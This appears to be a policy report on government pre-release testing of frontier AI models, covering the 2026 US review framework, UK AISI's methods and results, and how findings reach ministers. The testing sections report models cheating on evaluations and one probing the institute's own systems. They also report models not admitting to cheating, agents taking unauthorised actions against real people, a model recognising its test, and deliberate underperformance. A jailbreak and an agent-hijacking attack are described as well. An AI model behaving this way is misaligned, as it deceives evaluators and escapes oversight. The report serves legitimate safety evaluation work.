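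Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. That makes the results more accurate, but the government learns of a danger only after the developer has planned its launch. A better arrangement would combine a short test of a checkpoint some weeks earlier with a full test of the launch-ready model.

Axios also reported that employees would have limited access to a model under review. Nolan took this to mean the company's own staff, and noted that many earlier proposals overlooked internal use. If she is right, the framework would reduce the risk of harm inside the company for up to thirty days. It would also give developers a reason to keep the review short, because they could not fully use their best model until it ended, and the framework sets no minimum period to prevent this.

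The framework exempts open-weight models and explicitly leaves them unrestricted once they are released, according to Axios. Models that cannot be recalled after release therefore skip the review. The exemption also leaves out the Chinese models that worry Washington most, though a voluntary American framework could hardly have reached them. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), one person familiar with the discussions said that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces" and that "China doesn't care about that".

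Washington could, however, ask American companies that publish weights to take part. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials had told the industry they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. Some of these companies would welcome being included. Nolan reported that they worry customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

### The secrecy and the lawsuit

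The White House decided not to publish the framework, and the order does not require it to, as Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) pointed out. Companies outside the process, members of Congress and allied governments had to guess at the rules. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported on 9 September that a coalition of groups from left and right wanted the framework published. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News, and on 13 October, when Conner listed the questions it left open.

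On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a nonpartisan American nonprofit, filed a request under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to government records unless an exemption applies. It asked for the text of the framework, the names of the participating companies, and the legal authority behind the framework. On 1 September it sued the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, and the Commerce and Treasury departments, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026).

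The central legal argument in Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) is that the order classifies only the benchmark in the framework. The government had also shown the document to private companies, and an unnamed White House official had told Axios that an unclassified document did not have to be broadcast to everyone. Protect Democracy asked for speed because new models were already going through the review and California's legislature was about to vote on AI standards without having seen the federal rules.

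The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that, in the reply of 30 October, officials said they had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and withheld every page. They cited national security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the confidentiality of presidential and internal discussions as grounds for withholding the framework itself. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these grounds.

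Another 28 records are messages telling AI companies which partners could have a covered model before release. The earliest is dated 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 and five weeks before the framework was finished, so officials were evidently clearing partners before they had settled the rules for it.

The government has good reasons to keep part of the framework secret. A published benchmark would show developers how to score just below the threshold, and it might show attackers which abilities the government fears most. Lists of partners can reveal a company's customers. The number of days, the event that starts them and the office that receives the model are much less sensitive. Unless these terms are published, an allied institute can't plan its tests around the American ones, a smaller developer can't tell how long to hold back a launch, and Congress can't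 check whether agencies are getting the time the order envisaged. The government could publish them on a single page and keep the rest secret.

### One official sets the standard and applies it

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for having the director of the NSA both set the standard for a covered frontier model and decide whether a model meets it. No expert outside the agencies can catch a mistake.

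The order appears to give the director the final decision on individual models. It names nobody else to judge them, and BGR also reads it this way. But the wording is slightly ambiguous. The order assigns "such a determination" to the director right after a clause about choosing the threshold, so the phrase could refer to the threshold alone.

If the threshold is too high, a dangerous model stays outside the framework and the government may never ask for access to it. If it is too low, testers spend their thirty days on models that raise no concern. Because the benchmark is classified, outsiders could not detect either error, and the director would have little reason to look for faults in a standard the agency set itself.

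The Federation proposes that the Department of Defense appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as outside assessors. These centres have secure buildings and qualified staff, and they take no money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners, which the order does not define.

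These centres would be independent of the companies but less independent of the government, because many of them depend on the same department that the NSA belongs to. The Federation accepts that an extra assessor takes time and considers the delay manageable. With a thirty-day ceiling, though, each day of outside assessment before access begins could shorten the testing period. The assessors would be more useful checking the benchmark and the threshold once or twice a year, when they would not be holding up a launch.

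### Risks outside the cyber threshold

The order's threshold depends on cyber capability alone. A model that is mediocre at breaking into networks would not be a covered frontier model, even if it could help a beginner produce a dangerous biological virus, so the framework would give no warning about it. The same is true if such a model is unusually good at deceiving its overseers or manipulating people.

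Axios reported that the August framework uses a wider phrase, "national security risks", which might include biological weapons. But the order provides for benchmarks only of cyber capability, and developers can't be expected to act on a term the framework doesn't define. President Biden's 2023 order at least set a separate, much lower reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological data.

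CAISI tests for biological and chemical risks under its own agreements, so officials may still hear of such a model in time if the developer chooses to hand it over early enough. Governments also need the most notice for biological risks, because new rules on DNA orders can take almost a year. A country that adopts a framework like the American one should add a biological threshold from the start, even a rough one, and review any model that meets either threshold.

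## Test the model in the days available

An institute that has a model for thirty days or fewer must do much of its work before the first day. The schedule below allows 14 days for testing and four for reporting, as in the earlier worked example. The order of the steps follows the AI Security Institute's account of its methods and how British and American testers worked on OpenAI's o1 model in 2024. The exact days are illustrative.

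| Days | Step | What the institute can prepare | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Connect to the model and try some familiar tasks | Accounts, computing power, security, rules agreed with the developer | Finding faults peculiar to this model |
| 2–3 | Run automated question sets | Questions, marking guides, scores of earlier models | Checking some of the marks by hand |
| 3–6 | Elicitation: get the model to show the most it can do | Practice tasks and a written procedure | Reading the model's failures and adjusting to them |
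| 4–12 | Expert review | Bookings, clearances, scenarios | The experts' hours with the model |
| 5–11 | Long agent tasks, such as attacks on simulated networks | The networks and the scoring | The running time of each attempt |
| 12–14 | Repeat doubtful tests and look for cheating | Software that flags suspicious runs | Reading the flagged runs |
| 15–18 | Write up | A draft report with gaps for the results | Checking the results and discussing them with the developer |

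Some steps overlap because different people do them. Biologists can question the model while its attacks on simulated networks are still running.

### Preparing the tests

UK AISI writes, reviews and approves its experiments before it connects to a new model, a practice it calls preregistration. It also drafts the report beforehand, including the kind of headline claims it expects to make, so testers mainly have to add results. It regularly runs the same tests on public models to get scores for comparison.

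Other preparation depends on the developer, whose own testers know best how to get good results from the model. UK AISI wants to talk to them before and during its tests and to see their scores. The containment rules also have to be settled before day 1, and they may change. In August 2026, OpenAI announced a review of how it agrees on the scope of outside tests and how it handles requests for internet access or lowered safeguards.

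Elicitation is the hardest step to prepare because nobody knows a new model's quirks in advance. The early version of o1 often made mistakes when it called software tools or formatted its answers. Such mistakes can give a model a score of zero on a task it could otherwise solve. The technical report by US AISI (now CAISI) and UK AISI (2024) describes how the testers ran practice tasks, read the results, adjusted the instructions and software, and then ran the full set of tests. Some faults remained, so they went back to the practice tasks and then ran the full set again. A schedule with time for only one full run is therefore too tight.

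Refusals can also hide a model's ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model scored 48% on questions about correcting errors in laboratory procedures, but 63% after adjusting for the questions it refused. Testers who have a version of the model that doesn't refuse can skip this adjustment.

Extra computers speed up only some parts of testing. An institute can run ten simulated attacks at once, but this doesn't make any single attack faster, because each step depends on the result of the one before. Expert review is slow because specialists are scarce, and UK AISI's specialists usually try each scenario only once.

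Eighteen days is too short for a human uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with the model and with ordinary tools such as internet search, because these studies need volunteers and careful design. An institute can run one on an earlier model and use the results to decide which automated scores should cause concern.

### What short tests have found

US AISI and UK AISI published their first joint results in November 2024, in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. The two institutes ran separate tests and compared the new model with three existing ones. A month later, they followed the same approach in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, with four comparison models. Both times, they gave the developer their findings before launch.

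The cyber tests were "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model has to find a piece of text hidden in a computer system. The American set had 40 public challenges. The British set had 47, of which 32 were private, so the models were less likely to have seen those answers in training. The table gives each model's score, with the best comparison model's score in brackets.

| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
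|---|---|---|
| Cyber challenges (US) | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| Cyber challenges at apprentice level (UK) | 36% (29%) | 36% or 46% (46%) |
| Improving machine-learning models (US) | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

Many of these differences are small. On the American set, Sonnet was one challenge behind the best comparison model and o1 was four ahead. o1 solved three challenges that no other model had solved, all involving cryptography. Otherwise, the institutes judged o1 largely level with the comparison models.

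Sonnet's results were more concerning. It mostly scored well below human experts on biology research questions, but sometimes beat them when it had access to specialist software. Both institutes also bypassed the safeguards on the version they tested, using known attacks and, for the British institute, some private ones.

The o1 results also show how uncertain a single score can be. The public summary gives o1 36% on the British apprentice-level challenges, while the technical report gives it 46%, matching the best comparison model. A minister who read only the summary would have thought o1 was clearly weaker than an existing model.

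The same row has a second oddity. The four comparison models for o1 were the upgraded Sonnet and the three models Sonnet was compared with in November. None of the four scored above 36% in November, but one scored 46% in December on what appears to be the same set of challenges. The testers may have allowed more attempts or improved the software around the models, so a change in testing method alone can evidently raise a score by ten points.

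The 2025 tests concentrated on safeguards and led to fixes. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes two projects. In the first, CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user, and used the time to learn how the system worked. It found two security flaws only after the release in July. The testers first thought attackers could not exploit the flaws, and stopping there would have given OpenAI false reassurance. On further analysis, they combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI reporting them.

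The second project began in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. UK AISI looked for ways around the safeguards against biological misuse, especially "universal jailbreaks", methods that work on a wide range of forbidden questions. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and UK AISI attacked them again. The teams met about once a week, and UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. By the end, an attacker developing a universal jailbreak would have set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned the account before the jailbreak was finished.

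Others were testing ChatGPT Agent at the same time. VentureBeat's *OpenAI's red team plan* reports that 16 researchers with relevant doctorates submitted 110 attacks, that 16 of these attacks exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds, and that engineers fixed the problems before launch. These accounts rely heavily on OpenAI, which has an interest in presenting its product as well tested. Still, the British project suggests that safeguards benefit from months of repeated attack and repair, and a thirty-day window is too short for that.

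The most alarming results came in April 2026. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found that the model solved 73% of expert-level challenges. No model had solved any at that level before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete the 32-step attack on a simulated company network that UK AISI later used to compare open-weight models. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

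UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once somebody had given it a way in. The test used an undefended, simulated network and didn't penalize the model for setting off alarms, so a government that took the result as proof that well-defended banks were at risk could have issued a false warning. The simulation was much closer to the conditions at a small business with old software and no security staff.

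### A later version of the same model

UK AISI then received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview and repeated the tests. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the results. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, dates them to mid-May, about five weeks after Anthropic announced the model.

| Simulated network | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
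|---|---|---|
| Company network, 32 steps | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts | Completed in 6 of 10 attempts |
| "Cooling Tower", a network with industrial control systems | Not completed | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts |

With only ten attempts, luck could explain the gap on the first network. If the two checkpoints were equally good, the later one would still come out at least this far ahead about 18% of the time. A real improvement is more likely because the later checkpoint also completed the second network, which no model had done before. The earlier checkpoint had got stuck in that network's office systems before reaching the industrial equipment.

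According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, Anthropic's partners also received the later checkpoint. The April scores therefore understated the abilities of a model that organisations outside Anthropic could use. A government relying on the first test would have missed this danger, even though the testers made no mistake.

A change of version between testing and release can also cause a false alarm. The version of o1 that the institutes tested lacked some of the safeguards planned for release, so a test of how readily it gave dangerous help could have made the product look worse than it was. Testers can detect either error by repeating some of the same tasks on the release version. An institute should keep a short set of tasks for this purpose that it can run in a day.

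In 2024, UK AISI considered doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, which are available earlier and resemble the model the developer will release. This would provide more warning, but the institute did not know how to define a close enough resemblance. The Mythos results make the idea look riskier, because even two checkpoints of one model differed on the tests that mattered most.

### Too little computing power

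A model working on a long task reads and writes many tokens (word fragments). Testers limit the number, and a model that reaches the limit fails the task even if it was close to solving it. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) measured how much this limit affects test results.

The institute estimated the length of cyber task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. The best models managed tasks of about two hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 14 hours with a limit of 50 million. UK AISI had earlier estimated, using the smaller limit, that this length doubled every 4.7 months. At that pace, the sevenfold difference equals about 13 months of progress, so a test with too small a limit can make a new model seem only as capable as one from a year earlier.

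Token limits affect results most on the longest tasks. No model that UK AISI tested completed the 32-step network attack with fewer than 30 million tokens, and about 8% of UK AISI's shorter cyber challenges needed at least 10 million. An institute that set a limit of 5 million to save time and money would have reported that no model could complete the attack, and a government would have missed the danger.

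Testers can recognise this error by plotting the score against tokens used. If the score is still rising when the tokens run out, the result is only a lower bound. Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens per attempt. But on a set of health questions, every model's score levelled off within the usual limit, so an institute does not need a large token allowance for every test.

At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, ten attempts at a task would cost $10,000 if each used 100 million tokens. Tasks that would take a person a week can need billions of tokens per attempt. Ten attempts at one such task, using a billion tokens each, would cost $100,000, or 1% of CAISI's yearly budget.

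Earlier work by UK AISI and the security company Irregular suggests a way to choose the token limit. The cost per solved task should be high at very small limits, because the model rarely succeeds. It then falls as the limit increases, and rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. The limit where this cost is lowest gives the most successes for the money. An institute that wants to know the worst a rich attacker could do should set a higher limit, and report the cost with the score so that officials know who could afford such an attack.

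### Cheating and leaked answers

Some high scores come from cheating, which UK AISI defines as going outside the task or breaking its rules to reach the goal. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, found that every model it examined tried to cheat in some cyber tests. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked computers outside the task, or probed the testing software for the answer. When a tester's error made one task impossible, the model working on it ran code on an outside service to try to reach UK AISI's own systems, which set off a security alert.

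Successful cheating produces a false alarm about the skill under test, because the model appears to have solved a problem that it only avoided. Models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention it either. UK AISI uses a second model to flag suspicious runs, and its staff read the records before publishing a result. These checks take time, so cheating can also delay a correct warning. In the worst case, it can ruin a test. UK AISI reports that cheating seriously affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models.

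Testing can also do harm. UK AISI's *Incident Report* records that the institute stopped every run and spent days reviewing all 122 after agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in July 2026.

A model may also know an answer from its training data. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on a public test of whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI warned that the score might be too high, because in one case the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and succeeded by recalling a different one. OpenAI therefore built a second test from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. Astra still did much better than its predecessor and found two flaws that nobody had reported, so concern about its abilities was justified even if the public score was inflated.

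A test can accidentally reveal its answers. In one biology test, models had to pick out which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many were correct. Some checkpoints inferred that only one was correct from a label the testers had left in the software. OpenAI has retired the test. It also corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions 19 days after launch because the test had been set up incorrectly. A government institute could make either mistake, and the best way to notice one is to read a sample of complete runs.

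### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Testers can then miss a danger, mainly when they are testing what a model chooses to do when nobody has told it to misbehave. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* reports that in April 2026 an AI agent in one of the institute's closed test environments identified the institute by name and reconstructed part of its recent research, despite measures to prevent this.

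Whether a model recognizes a test matters less when the question is whether it can break into a network, as long as it is trying its best, but it might not be. OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on tests deliberately and found that it could do so without detection. That doesn't show that the model would do so without being told to, but it removes one reason for trusting a low score. OpenAI also cautions that finding no failures in its tests does not establish that Astra is reliable in other settings.

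The signs of this error are indirect. The model may write in its reasoning that it is being tested, or its behaviour may change when testers make the setting more realistic. An institute can also compare the test results with records of the model's internal use, if the developer will share them. If the model behaves well in the tests but badly with the developer's staff, the test results are misleading, whatever the reason.

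### What to say after 3, 10 and 30 days

An institute can report that a model has an ability much sooner than it can report that the model lacks one. If a model completes a simulated attack once, and a tester has read the run and found no cheating, that version can do it. Failures are weaker evidence, because a model that succeeds in one attempt out of ten will fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time, and a real attacker can keep trying. With 95% confidence, ten failures in a row rule out only success rates above 26%, and thirty rule out only those above about 10%. These figures apply only to the model version, software and token limit used in the test.

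The wording below allows for these differences. It assumes that someone has read the runs behind any alarming result.

| Time | If the tests found a danger | If they did not |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | "The model did much better than earlier models at [task]. We are now testing whether this holds up." | "Quick automated tests found no large increase. They could have missed one." |
| 10 days | "This version completed [task] in [number] of [number] attempts, with [number] tokens each and no active defenders." | "The model failed [task] in all [number] attempts. Its scores had [or had not] stopped rising when the tokens ran out." |
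| 30 days | "Experts confirmed the ability, and we found it again in the release version. The safeguards held for [number] hours." | "Repeated tests and expert review found no sign of the ability in the release version. Updates or new tools could change this." |

Three days of testing cannot give any reassurance about how a model behaves over long periods. Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview for 24 hours before letting more of its staff use it as an agent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most worrying behaviour appeared only in later internal use, and that Anthropic found long runs on networks hard to test quickly.

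By day 10 of the schedule above, an institute has results from elicitation and the first long tasks, but the experts are still working and nobody has repeated the doubtful tests. The institute can give a firm warning if the model has succeeded, but only a provisional answer if it has failed. By day 30, the institute can have finished the expert review and tested the release version. It still can't call the model safe, a limit that US AISI and UK AISI stated in their o1 report.

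If the institute gets access thirty days before launch, it will not have its most complete results until launch day. It should therefore send its ten-day findings as a warning and use the remaining time to confirm or correct them.

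## Get the findings to ministers before launch

An institute that finds something alarming during testing still has to get the result to somebody who can act on it. In Britain that is usually a minister in the Cabinet Office or, for the biggest decisions, the Prime Minister. In the United States it is the Commerce Secretary or the White House. Official documents in both countries describe where the testers belong in government and what their work is for, but give much less detail on who must receive a result and how soon.

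### The path in Britain

Until July 2026, UK AISI reported to the science and technology secretary, so a warning about cyber-attacks had to go to another department, the Cabinet Office, to reach the security minister. The reorganisation of 22 July moved the institute into the Cabinet Office too. The government also gave the new AI taskforce the support of a "Prime Ministerial adviser on AI", so the Prime Minister now has someone close by who should understand test results. By September, the minister for AI was signing his letters from the Cabinet Office (Narayan, 2026). On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham added a cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs himself (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

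The institute's duty to report is much vaguer than its place in the structure. Narayan told Parliament in March that the institute worked with "the national security community", and in April that its role was to build an evidence base "to inform government decision making", according to Parallel Parliament. Neither statement sets a deadline for telling a minister about an alarming result.

Ministers have made a firmer promise to Parliament. As science secretary, Peter Kyle committed to keeping both Houses updated on the institute's work (Kyle, in *Letter AI Security Institute*), though he set no dates. In September 2026, the chair of the Commons science committee still had to ask Narayan, in a letter published on the UK Parliament website, which reporting requirements covered incidents like a recent one involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face.

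Personal contact has filled some of the gap. The New York Times reported that in May 2026 Jade Leung was both the institute's chief technology officer and an AI adviser to the then Prime Minister, Keir Starmer. This gave results a direct route to him, but one that could disappear when either job changed hands, and Starmer left office within weeks. A government should write down the names of the person who makes the call and a deputy.

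### The path in the United States

CAISI formally reports to the White House through NIST and then the Commerce Secretary. The administration's plan to have three senior CAISI officials report directly to the White House would bypass both.

The executive order of June 2026 created a second route that is not connected to the first. Its five steps run from the classified benchmark to release, and none includes telling the President or a cabinet member what the tests found. The framework that followed in August shares the review among officials from several parts of the administration, with no single office in charge. If CAISI finds a danger under its own agreement with a developer, it could report to the Commerce Secretary, to the officials running the review, or to both.

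| Link | What official documents settle | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI to its minister | The institute is in the Cabinet Office and informs government decisions | Which results must go up, and how soon |
| Minister to Prime Minister | A taskforce, an adviser and a cabinet committee | Who calls the Prime Minister about an urgent result |
| UK AISI to security agencies | They work together | Whether the agencies hear before or after ministers |
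| CAISI to the Commerce Secretary | CAISI is part of NIST, which is in the Commerce Department | Which results must go up, and how soon |
| Commerce Secretary to the White House | Several agencies share the review of covered models | Who passes on a result, and to whom |

Outsiders used to be able to check part of the American path by reading CAISI's reports on the safety of AI systems. ABC News described a halt to these reports, but it was not complete. CAISI published an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in mid-June, and in July it published one of Kimi K3 jointly with UK AISI. Both models are foreign, so the halt may apply only to American ones, but two reports are too few to be sure.

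The Commerce Secretary may still hear just as much after publication stops. A private report can even reach the Secretary sooner, because nobody has to remove secrets from it first. But everyone outside the administration is less informed. Hospitals, state governments and allies without early access have to wait for an official to contact them, and Congress loses the dates it would need to work out whether a warning came before a launch.

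### Mythos Preview: who knew what, and when

The best-documented test of both paths is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected organisations on 7 April 2026 because of its skill at hacking. Several of the most important dates are still not public.

| Date in 2026 | Event | What officials had to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Late March | Researchers find a draft announcement in an unsecured Anthropic data store | Leaked company documents |
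| Before release, day not public | Anthropic briefs senior US officials, including CISA and CAISI | The company's account |
| Day not public | Anthropic briefs UK officials | The company's account |
| Day not public | UK AISI gets access to the model | Its own tests, from then on |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model and opens it to partners; the US Treasury Secretary and the head of the central bank meet bank chiefs | The company's account, as far as is known |
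| April, day not public | UK financial regulators and the Treasury hold urgent talks with the National Cyber Security Centre | Unclear |
| 13 April | UK AISI publishes its results | UK tests |
| 15 April | Two British ministers write to business leaders | UK tests |
| 28 April | The technology secretary tells reporters that other countries want to learn from the tests | UK tests |

Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* describes the events up to 7 April and the British regulators' talks. Anthropic had been in a legal dispute with the Pentagon since February, when the administration told federal agencies to stop doing business with the company. Anthropic still briefed the two civilian agencies. Its co-founder Jack Clark said afterwards that "the government has to know about this stuff" and promised similar briefings on later models.

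The leak forced Anthropic to confirm that the model existed and led it to bring its announcement forward to 7 April. An institute that had planned its tests around the original date would have lost the days in between, through no fault of its own or of its contacts at the company.

Accounts conflict on whether UK AISI had the model before then. Digital Watch wrote that no independent technical authority had prior access. On 16 June a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of very few able to use Mythos and Fable before their release, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications* (2026). The minister may have meant Claude Mythos 5, a newer model that Anthropic also had by then. The institute still probably had some early access to Mythos Preview, because its published tests included ten long attempts at a network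 attack, and six days would have been very little time to run the tests, check them and write them up.

How well the channel worked depends on when UK AISI first had access to the model, and that date is not public. Anthropic's partners got the model on 7 April. If UK AISI first ran it that day, it had no time to test before release, and its results were published six days later. If it had two weeks, ministers could have known the main result before any partner did. The latest they could have heard is 13 April, when the results were published. The government could settle the matter by publishing the dates when the institute first had working access and when it first reported to a minister. Neither date would reveal anything about the model.

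### The company's word and the testers' findings

Officials who acted in April were working from two bodies of evidence that press accounts often ran together.

| Question | What Anthropic announced | What UK AISI found by testing |
|---|---|---|
| Can it find flaws in software? | Yes: thousands, including some in every major operating system and web browser | Yes: it found and exploited flaws by itself in test systems |
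| Can it carry out a whole attack? | It combined several flaws to take full control of a machine | It completed a 32-step attack on a simulated, undefended company network |
| Who could use it to do harm? | Company engineers without security training got working attacks overnight | The published tests measured the model working alone |
| How exposed is the public? | Over 99% of the flaws it had found were unpatched | Small, poorly defended networks are at risk; the tests did not cover defended ones |

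In *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, the law firm CMS noted that sceptics would call Anthropic's claims a publicity stunt, and answered them with the British results, which came from people with nothing to sell. Those results support the general claim that the model was unusually dangerous, but they do not confirm the number of flaws or the share left unpatched, which officials had to take on trust.

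On 7 April, the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called in the heads of the big Wall Street banks, sooner than public test results could have supported. Neither of them is on CAISI's formal reporting path. They probably relied mainly on what Anthropic had said, which was enough to justify a meeting because the banks would have lost only an afternoon if the company had exaggerated.

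British ministers waited until they had a test result before publishing their letter to businesses. Wiggin's *Government publishes open letter to businesses* quotes the letter, in which Kendall and Jarvis said UK AISI had found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier model. According to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026), the letter came out two days after the institute published its results, and Richard Horne, the head of the National Cyber Security Centre, published his own in the Financial Times at about the same time. Two days is very little time to draft a letter and clear it with two departments, so the ministers had presumably either seen the results before the public did or started writing based on the company's briefing and added the test result later.

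A company's own warning is enough to justify telephone calls, meetings and first drafts. A minister should want a test before doing anything expensive or hard to reverse, such as taking public services offline for repairs. Companies can also wrongly reassure ministers, and then only a test will reveal the danger.

Governments without their own testers had much less information. CMS cited reporting that the European Union had been largely left out of discussions about Mythos, and that it was unclear whether the Commission's AI Office had access. The British publication was the first independent evidence for these governments, which explains the interest that Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, described in Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). UK AISI could have helped them more by sending allied governments a short private summary as soon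 as it was sure of the main result.

### The letter of 29 November 2026

UK AISI's most prominent warning so far is *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, which the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), wrote on Sunday 29 November about the speed of AI development. The next day, Burnham read parts of it to the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of Commons committees. The government published the four-page letter (AI Security Institute, 2026) on its website that afternoon.

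Burnham read out two passages by the directors. In the first, they said they saw evidence that AI companies were speeding up development by using AI to build their next models. They called it highly uncertain how far this would go, including whether AI could come to build more capable AI with no human involvement, which is known as recursive self-improvement. In the second, they concluded that they believe, "though remain highly uncertain," that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026) includes a transcript. In a third passage, quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they added that there is no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems.

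These passages describe the direction of the whole industry and name no model, released or unreleased. Unlike a test result that arrives two weeks before a launch, they cannot trigger a deadline tied to a particular release. A government needs both kinds of warning. The broad kind can justify new laws, budgets and negotiations, which take too long to leave until after a test.

The letter moved quickly because the Prime Minister already wanted to hear it. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on the Saturday, and he told MPs that he had taken "considerable advice" before speaking. He also knew that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, and that a recent attack, probably AI-assisted, had hit the Department for Work and Pensions. A warning that arrives in a quiet week, on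 a subject the Prime Minister has not been thinking about, may well take longer.

The government acted faster on some things than on others. Burnham asked for a rapid review of every department's cyber defences, mainly in response to the attack on the pensions department. *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) reports that on 2 December Narayan advised the public to open a second bank account in case of such attacks. The main response to the letter is an international agreement that Burnham hopes to reach under Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The G20 summit is in November 2027, and Burnham conceded that the world could not wait that long.

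The episode also shows how easily a finding can change before it reaches the public. The Straits Times, carrying a Reuters report, attributed to the letter the claim that self-improvement without humans "has come a lot closer in recent months". In Byrne's transcript, Burnham adds those words himself after finishing the quotation. The directors had called the prospect highly uncertain, but within hours readers around the world had seen a firmer claim attributed to the institute. If the letter had been about a particular model, a bank or a hospital might have acted on the wrong version.

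### What slows a finding down

Much of the delay comes from checks that each have a good reason. Suppose a second tester takes a day to confirm the result, the developer takes two days to comment, a security officer takes a day to decide who may read it, and the institute's director, the department's officials and the minister's private office take a day each. Done one after another, these steps take seven days. If testing has already taken 14 days of a 30-day window, ministers have nine days left, one more than they needed for their open letter in April. If nobody signs anything over a weekend, they have seven, which is too few for a similar letter.

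Some of these steps must overlap for the four days of reporting in the earlier examples to be realistic, but everyone still has a chance to object. The second tester, the developer and the security officer can work during the same two days. The director then takes one day and the minister's office another, and the department's officials receive their copy at the same time as the minister.

Checking the findings with the developer is the step most likely to delay them. Its engineers may know that a fault in the test produced the score, and an institute that doesn't ask them will sometimes embarrass itself. But once a company starts repairing a problem, everyone has a reason to wait for the repair, and the minister may hear of the danger only when it is supposedly over. Even after a safeguard is fixed, the model keeps the underlying ability, and anyone who gets round the safeguard can use it.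 The developer should therefore have a fixed time to correct facts, and the report should go to ministers when that time ends, with any disagreement noted.

Confidentiality mostly delays a finding after it has reached the minister. UK AISI shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies, according to The New York Times. A minister may know of a danger that power grid operators are not allowed to hear about. Companies can hold back evidence too. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, reminded Burnham at the November hearing that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report. Some of the secrecy around Mythos Preview was justified, because publishing details of unpatched flaws would have helped attackers. Governments can still warn operators to install updates faster and check their backups without giving those details.

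Classification restricts sharing in a similar way but is harder to undo. An official who has signed a confidentiality agreement can ask the company for permission to share. A classified result has to be declassified by someone with the authority to do so, and until then every reader needs the right clearance and often a secure room to read it in. The American benchmark is classified, so a score on it may be slow to reach anyone outside the agencies that built it. The testers can avoid some of this delay by writing the unclassified version first and putting the secret details in an annex.

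Doubt about the result causes a less visible delay, because nobody has to sign anything to keep testing for another week. The directors' November letter is a good model, because they sent the Prime Minister their conclusion while saying they were highly uncertain. Waiting for certainty would also have failed with Mythos Preview, because a later checkpoint beat the scores the institute had published in April.

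There are good reasons not to send everything to ministers quickly. Doing so could raise too many false alarms, and developers may share less with an institute if any remark by an engineer could reach a minister the next morning.

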